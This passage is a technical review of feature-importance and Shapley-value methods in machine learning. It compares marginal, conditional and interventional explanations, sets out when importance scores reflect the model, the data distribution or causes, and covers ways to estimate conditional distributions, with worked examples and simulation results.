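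The model level has a problem as well. Watson writes the hypothesis that marginal measures test as

$$X_j \perp \{Y, X_{-j}\},$$

meaning that feature $j$ is independent of the target and the other features taken together. The model $f$ does not appear in this condition. If a model ignores a feature that is correlated with the others, the condition is false, but the feature's marginal Shapley value is zero. A clear account of the dispute therefore needs more than two categories.

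### Five ways to be irrelevant

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define what it means for a feature not to matter, rather than defining importance. They distinguish functional, statistical, predictive and causal senses. The statistical sense has two versions, one for the feature alone and one that accounts for the other features.

The differences show up in a small example, a noisy version of one of theirs. Let $X$ be the dose of a drug, $M$ its concentration in the blood and $Y$ the patient's response, each measured from its average:

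$$M = X + U, \qquad Y = M,$$

where $X$ and $U$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The model is $f(x, m) = m$, which predicts perfectly.

Now suppose that $X$ is a test-strip reading of the concentration instead of a dose. Let $M$ have variance 2 and let $X = M/2 + W$, where $W$ is independent noise with variance ½. $X$ still has variance 1 and covariance 1 with $M$, so the three variables have the same joint distribution as before. The table shows whether $X$ matters in each case.

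| Sense | $X_j$ is irrelevant if | Describes | Dose | Test strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f$ never depends on $x_j$ | the model | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal statistical | $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ | the distribution | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional statistical | $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ given the other features | the distribution | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Predictive | the best achievable error is the same without $X_j$ | the distribution and a class of models | irrelevant | irrelevant |
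| Causal | setting $X_j$ never changes the distribution of $Y$ | the causes | relevant | irrelevant |

Raising the dose by one unit raises the response by one unit, yet the dose is conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information about the response once the concentration is known. Changing the number on the test strip has no effect on the patient. The model and the distribution are the same in both cases, so every score computed from them is also the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment or knowledge of where $X$ comes from.

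The example also shows that a feature such as $X$ can be conditionally irrelevant and still have a positive conditional Shapley value. For a patient with $x = 2$ and $m = 2$, the marginal Shapley values are 0 for $X$ and 2 for $M$, but the conditional ones are 1 each. This happens because Shapley values average over coalitions, and in the coalition without $M$, knowing $X$ helps prediction. Raskutti and colleagues saw this in simulations of such chains, where Sage, a Shapley method based on prediction error, assigned importance to the upstream features and did worse than every other method they tested.

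The paper proves that some of the five senses coincide under certain conditions. For instance, a feature that an experimenter assigns at random is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant. Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the outcome is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the features, and the other features never determine the value of the one in question. The insurer's records don't meet the second condition because age and experience determine each other. Each is therefore conditionally irrelevant, although the premium formula uses both.

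Predictive and conditional irrelevance coincide if the class of models is rich enough and the loss is sensitive to the target's whole distribution, not just its mean. With a weak class of models they can differ. Suppose $X_1$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and $X_2$ and $Y$ both equal $X_1^2$. Then $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known, but a linear model can't fit $Y$ without $X_2$, because no straight line in $X_1$ fits a parabola.

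The meaning given to "importance" affects which findings a laboratory would follow up. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve importance methods to 461 tumour samples, each with 300 molecular features, to see which features distinguish two types of tumour. Integrated Gradients, a functional method, gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probabilities change sharply with its value. Knockoffs, which test for conditional relevance, did not detect it. The opposite happened for one microRNA, which knockoffs ranked highly although the predictions barely changed with its value. The comparison can't show which method was better at finding biologically relevant features, because the right answer isn't known.

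### Which reference distribution for which purpose

A second paper, Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2022), splits the system level in two. It compares three reference distributions for the unknown features: marginal, conditional and truly interventional. The interventional distribution, $P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S))$, describes how the other features would respond if someone set the features in $S$ in the real world.

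Watson argues that the marginal, conditional and interventional distributions each suit different questions. The marginal distribution suits audits, where a regulator may want the model's output even for an unrealistic input, such as a teenage grandmother. The conditional distribution suits checks that should not penalise a model for extrapolating badly, and tasks such as image classification, where causal relations among the features are unknown or may not apply. Discovery and planning require the interventional distribution, because the conditional one "fails to distinguish between correlation and causation". This is a change from his other paper, which assigned both to conditional measures.

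Watson acknowledges that this advice is hard to follow because complete causal information is almost never available. His example uses records of 442 diabetes patients. To compute interventional values, he assumes that age, sex and body mass index come before blood pressure and cholesterol, which come before the remaining blood measurements. He admits that this oversimplifies the biochemistry.

The "rational" part of the method lets users choose a comparison group that fits their goals. In Watson's example, two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical records, but Bert won't give up carbohydrates and Ernie won't give up fat. Compared with different groups, body mass index scores 95 for Bert and 43 for Ernie, while blood pressure scores 29 for Bert and 67 for Ernie. These scores favor a low-fat diet for Bert and a low-carbohydrate one for Ernie. Watson computed them with the conditional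 distribution, although his own rule calls for the interventional one when the action is an intervention, such as a diet. Nothing in the records suggests losing weight would affect the two men differently, so their scores differ because of the comparison groups, not the disease.

### When one person needs several answers

Four years later, people who accept that the measures answer different questions still disagree about which measure answers which. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, assigns marginal Shapley values to debugging, "mechanism discovery" and causal reasoning, assuming that one can change features independently, and conditional values to predictive importance. Watson's first paper had assigned discovery to conditional measures. Separating the questions removed one source of confusion, but it didn't settle whether either measure can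 answer the causal question.

The separation also works best when each user has a single question. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) imagine a court and a hospital with the same model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the same correlated data. In court, $x_1$ records whether a convict has reoffended before, $x_2$ is race, and the model predicts reoffending. All the credit should go to $x_1$, to show that the model does not use race. In the hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate, $x_2$ is obesity, and the model predicts heart attacks. They argue that obesity should get some credit in this case, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

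To serve both users, they split each contribution to the conditional Shapley value into two parts. When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ and the features in $R$ remain unknown, its contribution is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S, x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S]}_{\text{through dependent features}}.$$

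The direct part is the effect of changing the model's input without updating the unknown features, and the other part is what the update adds. For the patient with $x = 2$ and $m = 2$, the conditional value of $X$ splits into 0 direct and 1 through dependence, while that of $M$ splits into 1 direct and 0 through dependence. From this split, an auditor can see that the model ignores $X$, and a reader interested in the data can see that $X$ carries information. But Michiels and colleagues note that the direct parts do not add up to the prediction.

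The split is also the same for the dose and the test strip. This weakens the hospital example. Obesity was credited there because weight loss would change the heart rate, but the score reflects only that obesity and heart rate are associated. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but they use conditional values because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

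Auditors can also need several answers. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different kinds of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race, and counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same if the attribute were changed. A model that never reads a person's race can fail both tests if it uses something that race affects. Watson found a related difference when explaining a model that imitates COMPAS, a risk score that American judges use in bail decisions. Race got higher importance scores under the interventional distribution than under the marginal one, which misses any effect race has through features such as prior offences.

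The conflict is sharpest in algorithmic recourse, which advises people on how to reverse a decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops could suppress a visitor's symptoms and change the prediction, but not whether the visitor is infected. An explanation faithful to the model may therefore lead visitors to game it with cough drops. Restricting the advice to realistic inputs would not help, because many people have no cough.

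Giving the visitor two separate scores doesn't solve this, because the visitor needs one action that works for both the prediction and the infection. Nor can the hospital simply drop symptoms from the model without losing accuracy. König and colleagues put the real-world outcome first. For an action $a$ and a person whose record is $x^{\text{pre}}$, they define the chance of improvement as

$$\gamma(a) = P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a), x^{\text{pre}}),$$

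where $Y^{\text{post}} = 1$ is the desired state after the action, in this case being free of infection. They then recommend the cheapest action for which $\gamma(a)$ reaches a level the person has chosen, such as getting vaccinated, and design the decision system to recognise the improvement. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) likewise holds that estimating the effects of such actions requires a causal model. In König and colleagues' method, the causal knowledge has to come from outside the predictor, and the guarantees hold only if it is correct.

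## The argument that on-manifold explanations describe the data

A claim about the data distribution requires less than a causal model, because the records themselves contain information about it. Frye and colleagues and Freiesleben and colleagues both argue that an on-manifold explanation of a good model can support such a claim. Together, their arguments amount to four premises:

1. An on-manifold explanation depends on the model only through its outputs on inputs that occur in the data.
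2. On those inputs, an accurate model is close to the optimal predictor, the function with the lowest expected error.
3. The explanation is therefore close to a property of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$.
4. That property tells us something about the process that produced the data.

The first premise and the step from an optimal predictor to the distribution both have short proofs. Applying the argument to a real model is harder, because nobody can check whether the model is close to optimal.

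### Models that agree on the data

Frye and colleagues define the manifold by $n - d$ equations, $\Psi_k(x) = 0$, where $n$ is the number of features and $d$ the number of latent variables. Adding a multiple of any $\Psi_k$ to any of the model's $n$ inputs changes the model's formula but not its output on the data. There are $n(n-d)$ ways to pair an input with an equation, so Frye and colleagues conclude that every model belongs to an $n(n-d)$-dimensional equivalence class of functions that give the same outputs on the data.

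The insurer's two premium formulas belong to the same class. The original was 2,000 − 10 × age − 20 × experience. If we replace "age" with age − 3 × (age − experience − 18), we get 1,460 + 20 × age − 50 × experience, the formula that gave such different marginal Shapley values.

The conditional value function can't distinguish two such models. It averages the model's output over $p(x' \mid x_S)$, which gives no weight to inputs that never occur. If $f$ and $\tilde f$ agree on the data, then

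$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde f(X) \mid x_S]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(X) - \tilde f(X)| \;\big|\; x_S\bigr] = 0.$$

Both models have the same $v(S)$ for every $S$, so they have the same conditional Shapley values. The proof doesn't use the Shapley formula, and it also works for any other explanation that evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

Because age equals experience plus 18 for the insurer's customers, we can even remove age from the formula, which makes the premium 1,820 − 30 × experience. The youngest customer's marginal Shapley values are now 0 for age and 450 for experience. The conditional values are still 225 each, because age still carries the same information about the premium. Frye and colleagues say that on-manifold values measure a model's dependence on the "information content" of each feature, rather than its algebraic dependence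 on the feature.

They tried this on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. A neural network used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 85% accuracy. They then trained it further, with a penalty for changing its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The resulting network was just as accurate and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of the people, but its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero. The on-manifold values of the two networks were similar. They were not guaranteed to be identical, because the proof applies only to models that agree on all the data, and these two differed slightly.

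Marginal scores can be almost unrelated to how a model behaves on the data. An example in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) divides a square into a grid, with all of the data in the cells on the diagonal. For a point in one of these cells, the marginal SHAP values depend on the model's outputs in that cell's row and column, which are otherwise empty. If two models, $g$ and $h$, make the same prediction for this point, we can keep the outputs of $g$ on the diagonal and copy those of $h$ into the empty cells. The combined model is exactly as accurate as $g$ but has the SHAP values of $h$ at that point. Without further assumptions about the model, those SHAP values therefore can't show what it has learned from the rest of the data.

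### What an optimal predictor represents

Each part of a simple scientific model can stand for something in the world, which Freiesleben and colleagues call elementwise representation. For example, in a linear model that predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades, the slope of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91) stands for the strength of the association between the two.

The individual units of a neural network generally don't have a meaning of their own. In one image network, for example, the same unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Changing a unit also often doesn't affect the prediction in the way its supposed meaning would suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose that only the whole function from inputs to output represents anything. They call this holistic representation.

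What the whole function represents depends on the loss that the learning algorithm minimises:

| Loss | Optimal predictor |
|---|---|
| squared error | the mean of $Y$ given $X$ |
| absolute error | the median of $Y$ given $X$ |
| share of wrong classifications | the most probable class given $X$ |
| cross-entropy | the whole distribution of $Y$ given $X$ |

All four come from $P(Y \mid X)$, which is undefined for impossible inputs. For example, no 20-year-old has 21 years of driving experience, so there is no true accident rate for a model to predict.

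Now suppose that a classifier is optimal under cross-entropy, so that its output for class $y$ is $p(y \mid x)$. Frye and colleagues show what happens to the conditional value function:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{cond}}(S) &= \int p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; f_y(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; dx'_{\bar S} && \text{(definition)}\\
&= \int p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; dx'_{\bar S} && \text{(the model is optimal)}\\
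&= \int p(y, x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; dx'_{\bar S} && \text{(product rule)}\\
&= p(y \mid x_S) && \text{(summing over the unknown features).}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term of the Shapley formula becomes $p(y \mid x_S, x_i) - p(y \mid x_S)$, which is the change in the probability of $y$ from learning the value of feature $i$ and no longer contains the model $f$. For a model that is optimal under squared error, the same steps give $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S]$ in place of $p(y \mid x_S)$.

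Suppose we toss two fair coins, and let $Y = 1$ if they land differently and 0 if they match (exclusive or, or XOR). When one lands heads and the other tails, the probability that $Y = 1$ is ½ if we know neither coin, ½ if we know one, and 1 if we know both. Each coin therefore adds 0 if we learn it first and ½ if we learn it second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼. These scores follow from the rule and the fairness of the coins, so they are the same for every optimal model.

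The derivation fails for the marginal value function, which draws the unknown features from $p(x'_{\bar S})$ instead of $p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, so the product rule no longer applies. Some of the resulting inputs may also be impossible, and $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined for those inputs.

### A check with 1,024 forests

Frye and colleagues tested the result on records of drug use. Ten yes-or-no features showed whether a person had used mushrooms, ecstasy and other drugs, and a random forest predicted whether they had ever taken LSD. It was right in 82.2% of test cases, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Because the features were few and binary, the researchers did not need to model the conditional distribution. For each coalition, they drew a random test record with the same answers for the features in that coalition.

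They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and used each forest's accuracy as $v(S)$. The resulting Shapley values measure how much accuracy a feature adds when the learning algorithm can use it. These values agreed with the on-manifold values of the single forest, while Tree SHAP, a fast method for tree-based models, roughly matched the off-manifold values.

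So one fixed model, evaluated only on realistic inputs, gave the same result as a thousand retrained ones. This is good evidence that the derivation can hold approximately for a real model. But all the forests came from the same algorithm and data, so both calculations would miss any pattern in drug use that forests tend to miss. The agreement therefore doesn't establish that the original forest was close to optimal. The test was also easy because exact matches were available.

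### Starting from a scientific question

Conditional Shapley values are only one way to get from a model to the distribution. Freiesleben and colleagues give a general procedure, which begins with a question about the data instead of an explanation method. It has five steps:

1. Write the question as a quantity $Q$ that depends on the distribution of $X$ and $Y$.
2. Check that $Q$ is identifiable, meaning that one could compute it from the optimal predictor $m$ and some further knowledge $K$ about the distribution.
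3. Find a property descriptor, a continuous function $g_K$ that turns any model into an answer and gives the right one for the optimal predictor: $g_K(m) = Q$.
4. Estimate the descriptor from a finite number of records.
5. Measure the uncertainty of the result.

In their example, an imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to know how students' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She has data on 395 mathematics students at two Portuguese schools. She asks what mathematics grade $Y$ to expect for each grade $X_p$ in Portuguese, which is $Q = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$.

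Her neural network uses all the features and minimises squared error, so the optimal predictor is $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. To get from $m$ to $Q$, she has to average over the other features, $X_{-p}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \;\big|\; X_p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = Q.$$

The knowledge $K$ that she needs is $P(X_{-p} \mid X_p)$, the distribution of the other features among students with a given Portuguese grade. Putting the trained network $\hat m$ in place of $m$ gives the descriptor

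$$g_K(\hat m)(x_p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat m(X) \mid X_p = x_p].$$

Plotting this against the grade gives a conditional partial dependence plot. An ordinary partial dependence plot would also include, at each grade, students whose other features make that grade very unlikely.

Laura estimates the curve by averaging the network's predictions for students with each grade. Few students share any one grade, so she adds six copies of the data in which she moves every Portuguese grade up or down by one, two or three points. She judges these changes realistic because students have good and bad days and teachers don't grade consistently. This assumes that a student with a 9 could have earned a 12 with all other features unchanged. If that is wrong, some of the copies are off the manifold.

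The curve suggests that the expected mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between 8 and 17. The 95% confidence bands are narrow in this range but wide on either side, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, not from averaging its predictions over a limited number of records.

Laura could have avoided the network, because the average of the actual mathematics grades at each Portuguese grade also estimates $Q$. Even if the argument is valid, the explanation it supports can therefore be less useful than a simple average. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when other means give a more reliable answer. They recommend a model when features are easy to record but the target is expensive to measure or not yet known, since the model can fill in the missing targets. Ewald and colleagues point out that statistical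 tests can detect associations directly, and that some importance methods are needlessly complex for this purpose.

Conditional permutation importance and conditional Shapley values are descriptors for other questions. The first step is hard for images and sound, because scientists rarely ask about individual pixels or audio frequencies.

### Why errors off the manifold do no harm

A trained model is never exactly optimal, so a small error in the model must not cause a large one in the answer. This is why a property descriptor has to be continuous. Continuity depends on how one measures the distance between two models, and Freiesleben and colleagues weight it by the data distribution:

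$$d(m_1, m_2) = \int L\bigl(m_1(x), m_2(x)\bigr)\, p(x)\, dx.$$

The distance between two formulas depends only on how they differ where there are data. The insurer's first two formulas differ only for customers who have probability zero, so the distance between them is zero and a continuous descriptor must have the same value for both. Conditional Shapley values meet this requirement, but marginal Shapley values differ between the two formulas, so they are not continuous in this sense and cannot be property descriptors.

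For Laura's curve, we can also bound the size of the error. Under squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(g_K(\hat m)(X_p) - g_K(m)(X_p)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat m(X) - m(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \hat m(X))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - m(X))^2\bigr].$$

The inequality holds because the curve averages the network's errors, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The right-hand side is the network's expected error minus the lowest possible expected error. Neither side depends on the network's outputs for unrealistic students.

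Even if all of the network's mean squared error of 8.9 were avoidable, the curve's typical error would be at most √8.9, or about 3 grade points. The real error is probably much smaller, because no model can predict grades perfectly from these features, but she doesn't know how much of the 8.9 is unavoidable.

The bound limits the average error over all students, so the error for rare grades can be much larger. If only 1% of students have a certain grade, the squared error for those students could be as large as 890 without breaking the bound, which is an error of about 30 points on a 20-point scale. The bound also assumes that Laura knows the conditional distribution exactly, but she has to estimate it.

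### When the model is not optimal

If we imagine repeating the training on many datasets $D$ from the same source, the expected squared error of an explanation splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[(g_K(m) - g_K(\hat m))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\bigl(g_K(m) - \mathbb{E}_D[g_K(\hat m)]\bigr)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\bigl[g_K(\hat m)\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

An analyst can estimate the variance by training the model repeatedly on different parts of the data. Those parts overlap, so the models resemble one another and the estimate is too low. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) notes that a correction for this improves the estimate but is valid only under strong assumptions that often fail in practice.

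Bias is harder to measure because that requires the optimal predictor, $m$. Laura's confidence bands assume that the learning algorithm is unbiased, so that its models average to $m$ over many datasets. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong and can't be tested.

Suppose that $Y = X^2$, that $X$ has a standard normal distribution, and that an analyst fits a straight line. The best-fitting line is flat, at a height of 1. With more data, the confidence band around it gets narrower, even though the true relationship is a parabola. A more flexible model would reveal this mistake, but no test can show that every such mistake is gone.

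A large prediction error does not prove that a model is bad either, because even the optimal predictor will have a high error if the target is hard to predict from the recorded features.

So it matters what an importance score describes. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) separates a feature's role in the true regression function from its role in one fitted model. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) add a third possibility, the learning algorithm, in *xplainfi*, a paper describing a software package for feature importance. They say that analysts usually have no direct access to the optimal predictor and must approximate it with a strong learner, for instance by searching over many types of model. In practice, measuring importance this way is very similar to measuring what the learning algorithm does.

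Ewald and colleagues doubt that analysts should always choose the most accurate model available, because such models take a lot of computation to train and can contain almost any interaction among the features. They also note that models with similar accuracy can lead to different interpretations. The bound for Laura's curve implies that two models close to optimal have similar curves, so if two models' curves differ a lot, at least one model is far from optimal. Agreement between the curves is weaker evidence, because models can share a bias.

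### What a score of zero means

People often use scores to decide whether a feature is associated with the target at all. Ewald and colleagues distinguish unconditional association from association given all the other features, which Raskutti and colleagues call marginal and conditional statistical relevance. Ewald and colleagues also consider association given a chosen set of features, which a doctor can use to check whether other biomarkers can fully replace the one in question.

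A feature can have one type of association with $Y$ without another. Under the XOR rule, $Y$ depends on whether two coins match. Seeing one coin alone doesn't help predict $Y$, so that coin has no unconditional association with $Y$, but it determines $Y$ completely once the other coin is known. The test-strip reading of a drug's concentration was the reverse case. It was associated with the patient's response on its own but added no information once the concentration was known.

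Conditional importance concerns a feature's association with the target given all the other features. Redrawing one coin's value given the other coin is the same as tossing it again. A perfect model is then wrong half the time, so the coin's importance is positive.

A non-zero score always implies such an association. If there were none, the altered records would have the same joint distribution of features and target as the real ones, and any model would have the same expected error on both. Because this holds for any model, the conclusion does not rest on the premise that the model is close to optimal.

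A score of zero is less informative. A poor model may have missed an association, but even a model that is optimal under squared error can ignore one. In the proof by Ewald and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $Y$ is normally distributed around $X_2$, with a spread set by the size of $X_1$. The best prediction under squared error is $f(x) = x_2$, which ignores $X_1$, so no change to $X_1$ affects the error. Yet knowing $X_1$ reveals a good deal about $Y$. When $X_1$ is near 0, $Y$ is almost exactly $X_2$, and when $X_1$ is 3, $Y$ is often several units away from $X_2$.

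The gap arises because a model needs to predict only the mean of $Y$ to minimise squared error. Under cross-entropy, the best model predicts the whole distribution of $Y$, so a conditional importance of zero does imply that $X_j$ adds no information. Raskutti and colleagues prove a similar result by comparing the best achievable error with and without a feature, under any loss that only the true distribution minimises. Squared error is also such a loss when the target is yes-or-no, because the mean of $Y$ is then the probability of a yes.

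The table summarises the results of Ewald and colleagues for several measures, including the conditional version of the Shapley method SAGE.

| Type of association | Measure | Non-zero implies association if the model is | Zero implies no association if the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| unconditional | accuracy gained from $X_j$ alone | optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | optimal under cross-entropy |
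| given all other features | conditional importance | any model | optimal under cross-entropy |
| given all other features | accuracy lost by retraining without $X_j$ | optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | optimal under cross-entropy |
| given a chosen set | accuracy gained by adding $X_j$ to the set | optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | optimal under cross-entropy |
| given at least one set | SAGE | optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | optimal under cross-entropy |

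Only conditional importance works for any model, and only in one direction. The accuracy gained from $X_1$ alone can mislead by giving $X_1$ a nonzero score when it is unrelated to $Y$. For example, suppose $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables and the model is a bad one, $f(x) = x_1$. With no features known, the average prediction is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. With $X_1$ known, the error rises to 2, so $X_1$ gets a score of −1.

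### How the measures do in simulations

Ewald and colleagues tested the measures on the simulated data in which ordinary permutation importance had wrongly marked $X_1$ and $X_2$ as relevant. The target depended only on $X_4$, $X_5$ and noise, and $X_4$ was a slightly noisy copy of $X_3$. They used the linear model and a random forest, both of which explained more than 99% of the variance in unseen records. Measuring the accuracy gained from each feature alone correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ as unconditionally associated with the target. Conditional importance and retraining without each feature in turn identified only $X_5$.

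Ewald and colleagues count this second result as correct too, but by their own equations, $X_4$ is associated with the target given the other features. The noise that separates $X_4$ from $X_3$ has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and affects $Y$. Removing $X_4$ raises the lowest achievable squared error by 0.02, while removing $X_5$ raises it by 2.01. An importance of 1% of the largest score is easy to mistake for zero on a chart. So a score that looks like zero can reflect a small but real association, even when the model fits almost perfectly.

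Non-zero scores can also mislead when a measure requires an optimal model. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 records with the target $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. Feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ was pure noise. They used random forests throughout. Ordinary permutation importance gave $x_2$ a score of 0.15, compared with 6.67 for $x_1$. In a test of conditional importance, $x_2$ scored 0.004, and neither $x_2$ (p = 0.11) nor $x_4$ (p = 0.40) had a statistically significant score.

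Retraining without each feature gave a different result. The scores of $x_2$ and $x_4$ were tiny, but both were highly significant, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-33}$ for the pure noise feature. This is probably because the forest software, by default, considers two random features at each split when there are four features, but only one when there are three. Removing a useless feature therefore changes how the forest uses the others, which would not happen with an optimal predictor.

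In their guide, Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals, then retrained it without each feature in turn. From the resulting scores, they concluded that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are each associated with rentals given the other features. The conclusion is plausible, but their theorem requires optimal models, and a forest with default settings that explains 90% of the variance may not be optimal. Conditional importance would have avoided this requirement, though it needs a good estimate of each feature's distribution given the others.

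### From the distribution to the process

The last step of the argument goes from a property of the distribution to the process that produced the data. This step is safe in a weak sense, because the process determines the distribution. A property of the distribution therefore rules out every process that would have produced a distribution without that property. For example, if Laura's curve is right, it rules out a process in which students' mathematics grades are unrelated to their Portuguese grades.

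Many processes could produce the same curve. For example, good teaching at one of the schools could raise both grades, or reading skills could help students understand mathematics problems. In his doctoral thesis, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2023) sorts explanations by whether they concern the model or the real-world phenomenon, and by whether they are associative or causal. The four premises lead to an associative explanation of the phenomenon. Frye and colleagues likewise claim only that on-manifold Shapley values, in the limit of an optimal model, explain how the information in the data "associates with the labelled outcomes". Laura can use her curve to predict a student's mathematics grade from their Portuguese grade, but she would need causal assumptions or an experiment to find out whether Portuguese lessons would raise the mathematics grade.

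## Estimating the manifold from a finite sample

The proof of the first premise assumes that the analyst already has $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. In practice, the analyst must estimate this distribution from a finite table of records for each of the $2^n - 2$ coalitions of $n$ features that are neither empty nor complete.

The obvious estimate averages the model's output over records that share the known values. Frye and colleagues could do this for the drug-use data because it had only ten yes-or-no features. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 records with continuous, independent features, and that values match if they fall within a band covering a tenth of the feature's range. Matching on one known feature leaves about 100 records, matching on two leaves about 10, and matching on three leaves about one. Correlated features leave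 more, but the number still falls quickly.

If an analyst uses only exact matches, the value of a continuous feature usually matches only the record being explained. Knowing any one feature then gives $v(S) = f(x)$, and the Shapley formula gives every feature the same score. The insurer's youngest customer had equal scores of 225 because age and experience determined each other. Exact matching would give the customer's phone number an equal share too. Chen and colleagues point out that the empirical distribution, which exact matching relies on, often gives plausible inputs a probability of zero, even in large samples.

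*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, divides the estimation methods into two families. Monte Carlo methods fill in the unknown features many times and average the model's output. Regression methods predict that average directly from the known features.

### Bell curves and near neighbours

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several Monte Carlo methods. The simplest assumes that the features are jointly normal. The analyst computes their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ from the training records, and the unknown features then have a normal distribution with mean

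$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

For example, suppose two jointly Gaussian features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the first is 2, the mean of the second rises to 1.8 and its variance falls to 0.19. A second method, the Gaussian copula, converts each feature to a normal scale by rank and then assumes the converted features are jointly Gaussian.

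A third method assumes no particular shape. It measures the distance $D$ between the record under explanation and each training record, using only the known features, and gives each training record the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The method then takes the unknown values from the nearest records and computes a weighted average of the model's output. The estimate is noisy when $\sigma$ is small because few records are useful, but increasing $\sigma$ includes dissimilar records and eventually turns the method into the marginal one. Even with a small $\sigma$, the method combines one record's known values with a neighbour's other values, so its inputs are only near the manifold.

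Aas and colleagues tested these methods on ten simulated features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions, for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. The marginal method had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.53 for the copula, 0.38 for the normal distribution and 0.31 for near neighbours. Near neighbours worked well for coalitions of up to three known features but poorly for larger ones. Using near neighbours for small coalitions and the normal distribution for large ones reduced the error to 0.20.

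The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk the most under the combined method lowered it the most under the marginal method. The true conditional values are unknown here, so the evidence that the combined method is better comes from the simulations.

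### A generative model and a surrogate

Frye and colleagues wanted methods that work for more complex data. Their generative method uses three neural networks. An encoder compresses a complete record into a few latent variables, and a decoder turns latent variables back into a record. A second encoder is trained to predict a distribution over the latent variables from the known features alone. To fill in a partial record, the analyst draws latent variables from that distribution and decodes them. This assumes that a few latent variables (between 2 and 16 in the experiments) account for all the dependence among the features.

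Their other method is a regression. A surrogate model $g$ sees a real record with some features masked, meaning replaced by a value that never occurs in the data, and tries to reproduce the original model's output on the complete record. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr],$$

averaged over records and coalitions. Records with the same known values can have different outputs, and the best single guess under squared error is their mean, which is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The surrogate therefore needs no model of the features, but it does have to be flexible enough to learn this mean for every coalition. Each new predictor also needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve many predictors.

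The same squared error can be used to compare methods on unseen records:

| Dataset | Marginal | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | not feasible |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | not feasible |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | not feasible |

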